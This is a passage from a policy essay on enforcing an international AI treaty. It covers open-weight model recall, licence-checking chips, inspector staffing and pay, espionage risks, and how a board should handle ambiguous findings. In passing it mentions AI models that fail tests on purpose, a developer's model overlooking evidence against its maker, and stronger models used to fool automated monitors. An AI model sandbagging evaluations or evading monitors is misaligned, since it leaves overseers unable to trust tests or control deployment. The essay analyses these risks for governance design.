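European authorities had even less success with Clearview AI. They fined the company, which has apparently not paid, and ordered it to stop collecting images of Europeans' faces and to delete those it had. In 2023, France added €5.2 million to its original €20 million fine because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. The Dutch authority, which fined Clearview in 2024, said it would look into holding the company's directors personally responsible.

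Sweden's data protection authority instead acted against a user. In 2021, it fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using Clearview without a proper legal basis. It also ordered them to train their staff and to make sure, as far as possible, that Clearview deleted the data they had sent it. The police were under the authority's jurisdiction and had to obey. Clearview made its largest concession in its home country, the United States, where it settled an Illinois lawsuit in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide.

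As with TikTok and Clearview, compliance depended more on what the company stood to lose than on how strict the order was. OpenAI wanted European customers, while DeepSeek had less to lose because it offered its chatbot free. A regulator without that leverage can still protect people from local users of the service, but it can't make the company delete anything.

### Weights that anyone can download

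An order to a developer has almost no effect once the model's weights are public. In February 2023, Meta released its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta got some websites to remove copies, but people went on sharing and modifying the model.

Recall fails because some copies are likely to survive even if almost everyone obeys. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model, the agency knows all of them, and each has a 99 per cent chance of obeying an order to delete it. Ten copies would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Popular models have far more downloads, the agency would know few of the people who downloaded them, and a single surviving copy is enough to make more.

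Open-weight models are now quite capable. In late October 2026, the French developer Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

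These models need less hardware than their size suggests. With a modest loss of quality, users can round each weight to half a byte, which shrinks a trillion-weight model from two terabytes to 500 gigabytes. A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it could run a private copy of a model the size of Large 4. Satellites would not detect that server, and its owner could use the model without a Mistral account.

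The agency would therefore have to do most of its work before a model's weights are released. Inspectors should test the model as an attacker would use it, with the safeguards removed and some extra training, because somebody will do both within days of release. A treaty could also require developers to offer the model as a hosted service for a few months first, so that they could see how people misuse it while they could still withdraw it. Supporters of open weights object that any such review gives large companies an advantage over university groups and start-ups, and that researchers and smaller countries need models that a foreign supplier can't withdraw. The shutdown in June strengthened the second objection. Limiting the review to the few most capable models each year would address much of the first objection.

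After a dangerous model is released, the agency can still make it harder to get and to use on a large scale. Hugging Face and similar sites could remove it, which would stop casual users but not determined ones, who could look for another copy. Cloud companies could refuse to host it. They would have to compare model weights to recognize altered copies, because a hash identifies only exact ones. A modified copy's weights usually stay close to the original's, but a customer could prevent the comparison by encrypting the files.

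A limit on hosting would do more against some dangers than others. A criminal group that wanted to run 1,000 copies at once to break into companies would need about 8,000 chips, at eight per copy, and almost all cloud companies would notice such a customer. Someone who wanted advice on making a poison would need only one copy for an hour. The agency could do little against that kind of use except give governments early warning. Open-weight models have tended to match the best hosted ones some months later, so when tests of a hosted model produce a worrying result, hospitals, software companies and others can estimate how long they have to prepare.

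### Chips that need a licence to run

A chip that stops working without regular permission would give the agency some control even over private copies. James Petrie described one version in 2024 in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. In outline, such a system would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity and the regulator's public key. It also installs firmware, the chip's built-in control software, that checks for a licence.
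2. The owner asks the regulator for a licence for that chip. It covers a set amount of use, such as 30 days of work.
3. The regulator checks that the chip is where the register puts it and that its owner is keeping the rules, then signs the licence with its secret key.
4. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the licence is meant for it and has not been used before.
5. The chip counts its work and stops, or slows down sharply, when the allowance runs out.

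The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can load the licence from a drive. The administration is also manageable. If all 20 million or so frontier chips needed a new licence every 30 days, the regulator would have to sign about eight per second, which an ordinary computer can do. Checking the owners would take more work than signing the licences.

Petrie thinks existing chips could support a basic version within about a year, since public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. But the owner would have to install the new firmware, and someone with a hidden stock of chips would have a strong incentive not to. An expert with expensive equipment and physical access to a chip might also defeat the check, though doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be hard. Purpose-built circuits would be safer, but Ansari cites an estimate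 that they would take years to spread.

The system would work best against smuggling. A stolen chip would stop within a month because its holder could not ask for a renewal without revealing where it was. The system would be a poor way to stop a particular model, because a chip counts operations but does not identify their purpose. Withholding a licence from a data centre would therefore stop a hospital's work along with a hacker's. It would also be slower than an order to the developer. With 30-day licences, a chip would run for another 15 days on average after the regulator decided to stop it. Daily licences would be faster, but a two-day failure at the regulator's office could then stop most of the world's AI chips.

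The main reason to hesitate over chips that need a signed license to run is that whoever held the signing key could halt another country's AI industry in a trade dispute or a war. A thief with the key could also license any number of hidden chips. Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in August 2025, arguing that they would give hackers a way in. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to accept chips that need the other's signature.

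Splitting the key among several states would reduce the danger, depending on how many have to sign. If a licence needs k of n signatures, n − k + 1 states can block it by refusing. If the United States and China each held one key and both had to sign, either could shut down every chip by refusing. With five holders and three signatures required, no state could issue or block a licence without two others. Even so, states should probably try this on chips sold under export licences, where the buyer has already accepted conditions, before they make all AI depend on it.

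### Would developers move to lenient states?

Strict enforcement may prompt developers to move abroad, which is a common objection to it, but a country can still penalize those that keep serving its customers. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance left China soon after its founding in 2017, later left Japan, and for years declined to name a headquarters. But it kept serving American customers, and in November 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

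AI developers have mostly responded to European rules by delaying products. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, months after its American release, and Meta launched its social network Threads there after a five-month delay. In 2024, Meta went further and withheld its new image-reading Llama models from Europeans, citing unpredictable regulation.

A market's influence over whether a developer complies depends on how much the developer earns there. If compliance costs €100 million a year and the developer keeps 20 per cent of its sales as profit, it should comply when the countries that apply the rules buy more than €500 million a year from it. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is 2.5 per cent of sales. The EU or the United States would easily exceed this share, but a small country on its own would not.

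The calculation works well for rules about testing, reporting and safeguards, because a seller has to meet them wherever its head office is. It works less well for a limit on training, because a developer could carry out a forbidden run in a lenient state and use the resulting model only inside the company, to do research or write software. Other countries could not enforce the limit by barring the model from their markets if it was never for sale.

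Moving a training run is harder than moving a head office. The chips come from the same few factories wherever the site is, and a site with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts. Home governments can also keep some control over companies that leave. Manus, an AI agent start-up, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, but when Meta agreed to buy it at the end of that year, China's commerce ministry opened a review of the deal. Still, some governments with cheap energy would welcome a large developer, and several Gulf states are already building very large data centres. If one of them stayed outside the treaty, members could best prevent forbidden training there by ending chip sales to it before the data centre was finished.

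## Staffing, protection of secrets and control over the agency

Every power described so far depends on people who know when to use it. The agency's staff would have to recognise a training run disguised as ordinary work, or a model that fails a test on purpose. Many of the people with these skills work for the companies the agency would inspect.

### Pay, numbers and budgets

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The OPCW's early 2026 vacancy notice, *Inspector (P-3)*, offers about $8,727 a month, or roughly $105,000 a year. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have few better-paid alternatives, but AI companies would be glad to hire an AI inspector. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years' service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues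 blame this limit for a loss of expertise.

Existing inspectorates are small and short of money. CNN puts the IAEA's staff at about 2,500, but only 350 are inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. The agency's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification, according to *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Member states froze the total at its 2025 level instead of adding the 3.8 per cent originally proposed to keep up with prices. Another €40 million of verification work depends on extra contributions. The OPCW has €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, according to its budget decision (2025). In the same decision, its members called on 32 states to pay overdue contributions.

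The EU's AI Office is smaller still. It had more than 140 staff in 2026, as Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports. In August, 71 people worked in the two units that handle compliance and the most advanced models, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts there in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

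Low pay is only one reason the AI Office has struggled to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in 2025 hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office could hire only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance nationalities. Britain's AISI could pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It had about 250 staff by August 2025, roughly 90 of them technical. An international agency could recruit from the whole world, but its members would probably press it to divide the jobs among their citizens, as the OPCW's members do.

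Most inspections don't require a leading AI researcher, which makes the pay gap less of a problem. If the agency visited 500 large data centres twice a year and sent five inspectors for a week each time, it would need 5,000 person-weeks, or about 125 inspectors who each spend 40 weeks a year on visits. Most of them would count chips, check seals and examine cables, which a good network engineer can do. The agency might need another 50 specialists to test models and look for disguised workloads. At $1 million each, these specialists would cost $50 million a year. That is more than the OPCW spends on all its verification, but a yearly fee of $25 on each of the world's 20 million or so frontier chips would raise about $500 million.

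Such a fee would give the agency a financial interest in the growth of the industry it is supposed to restrain. If governments fund the agency instead, the largest contributors can threaten to stop paying. The United States stopped funding UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in 2011 after it admitted Palestine, and UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget. An AI agency should hold a reserve large enough to keep inspecting for a year or two after a major contributor withdraws.

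### Borrowed staff, private auditors and automated analysis

The agency could borrow specialists from companies for a year or two while their employers kept paying them. But an engineer who will return to Google should not inspect Google or see OpenAI's methods. Since there are so few leading developers, this would keep borrowed staff out of most of the important inspections, though they could still help build the agency's tools. National AI institutes could lend inspectors with fewer commercial ties, though these inspectors might remain loyal to their governments.

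Licensed private auditors could do some of the work, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one. The agency could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself, changing them every few years and collecting the fees centrally. It would still struggle to find enough auditors. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as thin, and the companies that signed the White House accord are about to hire from it.

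AI models could also read logs and code much faster than people, but the best models belong to the companies under inspection. A developer's model might overlook evidence against that developer, and using it on the developer's own servers to inspect rivals would expose their secrets. The agency could instead run several open-weight models from different countries on isolated servers and plant fake violations to measure how many the models miss. These models would be some months behind the best ones, so an operator might use a stronger model to work out how to fool them. Using automated analysis to choose what people examine would be safer than using it to clear anyone of suspicion.

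### When inspectors spy

The UN weapons inspections in Iraq show how an inspectorate can lose its host's trust. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and gave it intelligence, including photographs from American spy planes. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme it had denied for years.

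Iraqi units kept moving evidence before inspectors arrived, so UNSCOM began to intercept their radio messages with help from American, British and Israeli intelligence. Some of these units also guarded Saddam Hussein, which made the recordings valuable to governments that wanted to overthrow him. In March 1999, The Washington Post reported that American agencies had also hidden their own listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without telling UNSCOM. By then the inspectors had left Iraq, shortly before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and inspectors did not return for nearly four years.

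The commission that replaced UNSCOM employed its inspectors directly. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the commission give them none in return. An AI agency should adopt both rules, but they would not protect it from outside surveillance. According to heise online, the US government under George W. Bush wiretapped the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, because it considered him too lenient towards Iran.

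Spying would be more tempting in AI inspections, because anyone with the chips to run a stolen model could use it immediately. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that countries with leading developers make poor inspectors, since they could go easy on their own companies or use visits to learn rivals' methods. It suggests that countries without leading developers, such as Australia, should take a leading part. This would remove one motive for spying, but Australia shares intelligence with the United States, and the Lowy Institute accepts that Beijing is unlikely to see it as neutral. A mixed team in which several countries watch each other would probably be easier for China to accept than a team from any one of them.

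### Shared equipment and narrow answers

The hidden equipment in Iraq is a good argument for letting both sides examine every monitoring device. For example, the agency could buy 100 identical sensors and let each side choose ten to take apart before it installs the rest. If someone had tampered with ten of the 100, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that at least one was among the 20 taken apart. If someone had tampered with only one, the chance would be 20 per cent. The experts would also have to recognise the tampering, which is realistic for a simple sensor but not for an advanced chip.

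Baker and colleagues also want to limit what information leaves the inspected site. At the strictest setting, inspectors learn only whether a check passed. That answer is one bit, while the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples contains 16 trillion bits, so even thousands of answers could not reveal its weights. But the answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one value out of about a million, so an inspector who could ask anything might learn exactly how much compute a developer had used on a new technique. The treaty should therefore fix the permitted questions in advance and limit how often inspectors can ask them.

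Customers' data need protection too. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request, or that operators could delete logs after a few days if no discrepancy appears. For monitoring tools that could also shut chips down, Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, so that no single government can use an inspection system as a weapon.

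### After an ambiguous finding

Most suspicious findings will have an innocent explanation. Suppose that one data centre in 100 is breaking the rules, and that a check catches 90 per cent of violators but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sites. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged sites would be violators. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flagged a site, the probability that it was a violator would rise to 77 per cent, and a third flag would raise it to 98 per cent. However, an agency that waited for all three flags would miss 27 per cent of violators. The calculation assumes that the checks go wrong for different reasons, which would not be true of two power meters with the same flaw.

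Baker and colleagues describe five increasingly severe responses to an unclear result, but leave open which bodies should carry them out. A treaty could divide the decisions as follows:

| Response | Who would decide | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Agency staff | Produce repair records or other evidence |
| Investigate the site more closely | The agency's head | Shield unrelated secrets and propose another way to settle the question |
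| Use more intrusive checks | A technical panel from several countries | Have its own employees examine the material first |
| Pause some or all of the chips | A majority of the governing board | Ask a judge to lift the pause |
| Impose a partial penalty | Two thirds of the governing board | Answer the whole case before the vote |

In the earlier example, a site could not account for 13 per cent of its computing. Its operator might first produce records of hardware failures. If these explained only half the gap, inspectors could re-run more jobs and interview more staff. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter a government from splitting a large violation into several ambiguous ones. Few governments would accept a penalty for an unproven violation, so it would be better to punish only a refusal to explain the gap or allow further checks.

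The board would also have to judge some evidence that it could not fully see because it contained company secrets or intelligence from a member state. The technical panel could examine the originals and give the board its reasons. The board should be especially careful with intelligence because other countries often can't check it. In February 2003, Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. This claim rested largely on an informant who later admitted that he had lied. The agency should be able to start a check based on an intelligence report alone, but it should need other evidence to establish a violation.

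No country has a veto on the IAEA's 35-member Board. On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against. But only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions, and any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can block them. Both would probably demand similar protection in an AI treaty. A reasonable compromise would let no state block an investigation but make penalties harder to impose. If a 35-member board needed a two-thirds majority to approve a penalty, 12 members could block it, so a great power would need allies to protect itself.

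Even a sound voting rule cannot control what governments do with a finding. Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA's vote, and the United States joined later that month. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July. The IAEA's director general later told the Board that the agency had stopped all verification on the ground in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026).

### A false accusation and a missed violation

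Iraq is also the clearest example of the harm a false accusation can do. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding stockpiles of forbidden weapons. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003 and found none either. Better inspections probably could not have prevented the invasion, because the American government did not trust the inspections already under way. In AI, a mistaken finding would more often lead to lost business or stolen secrets, unless the treaty permitted military strikes, as MIRI's draft does.

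Syria shows the harm that can follow from the opposite error, missing a violation. By 2014, Syria had handed over the chemical weapons it had declared, yet a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people in April 2017. Inspectors could search more widely only after the government fell. The OPCW reports that it has visited 20 of the more than 100 suspected locations since March 2025 and that Syrian officials have handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. A missed AI violation might leave far less evidence for inspectors to find later.

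An agency should decide separately for each step how many errors of each kind it will accept. It can tolerate many mistaken requests for repair records, but very few mistaken findings that a government has cheated. It should also publish its mistakes, because otherwise states will hear mainly about the ones that suit an accuser.

### Would states accept the agency?

Support for an international AI body is growing outside the two leading AI powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway have led an initiative for a body to monitor AI safety, and that 20 other countries have signed the initiative and the EU has backed it. Guterres said in 2023 that he favoured an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. On 24 November 2026 he told the Security Council that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", and that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust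 "because we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua).

Many poorer countries want access to AI as well as protection from it. At the Bridgetown summit, Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These pools could become part of a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members accept inspections and may share in peaceful nuclear technology. They would give small countries a reason to join, but not the United States or China, which don't need the chips.

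American officials have mostly opposed an international AI regulator. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI. Trump called the existential risks of AI a "hoax" in September 2026. His tone has since softened, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). This position leaves room for voluntary audits and an alert channel, but little room for foreign inspectors in American data centres.

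Chinese officials speak more warmly of international institutions. When Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI organisation in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. After the US and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced talks on AI as a formal outcome of the summit. The United States had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. But China's government does not appear to have said it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Its support for an organisation that spreads access to AI is little evidence that it would accept one that checks on Chinese companies.

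Researchers from both countries have found more common ground. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could help states pursue "shared AI safety commitments with greater confidence that others are upholding them". They examine verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, but stress that some methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research and testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries start by sharing information on emerging threats and on ways to detect dangerous abilities. Neither step requires an inspectorate, but both could produce methods and contacts that an inspectorate would need.

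AI companies are divided. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have since called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Each position also partly fits the company's interests. A slowdown could protect developers that are already ahead, and Nvidia earns more when everyone buys chips. Being willing to admit inspectors on an agreed date would be better evidence of a company's position than a general call for oversight.

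Sceptics doubt that inspections could work even if governments wanted them. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that anyone who wants a comprehensive ban must explain how to verify it. "Technically, this is practically impossible," he said, citing the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and the speed with which AI spreads and is built into other systems. He is largely right about a ban on particular uses and about models that anyone can download, but less persuasive about very large training runs, which still need thousands of chips from a few factories. His point about secrecy applies to those runs too, because a government could refuse to open its military data centres.

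### The danger of concentrated power

Some people who think inspections could work still oppose the agency because a government that gained control of it could use its chip register and licences against rivals, and large developers could shape its rules to keep out new competitors. Baker and colleagues, who support verification, warn that without adequate restraint it could "centralize information and power" and hinder innovation.

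The proposed limits on what inspectors monitor, what data leaves a site and who can approve enforcement would make abuse harder. But requiring several governments to agree could delay action against a model that is already causing harm.

Supporters reply that AI already concentrates power in a few companies and the governments that control them, as the American order against Anthropic's models showed. This argument holds only if the agency answers to a wider group. An agency run by the United States and China might restrain both, but it could also let them decide together who else may build advanced AI. Other countries would have good reason to demand seats on its board and a rule that its strongest powers expire every few years unless a broad majority renews them. However, a country that wanted to resume forbidden training might then only have to wait for the powers to expire.
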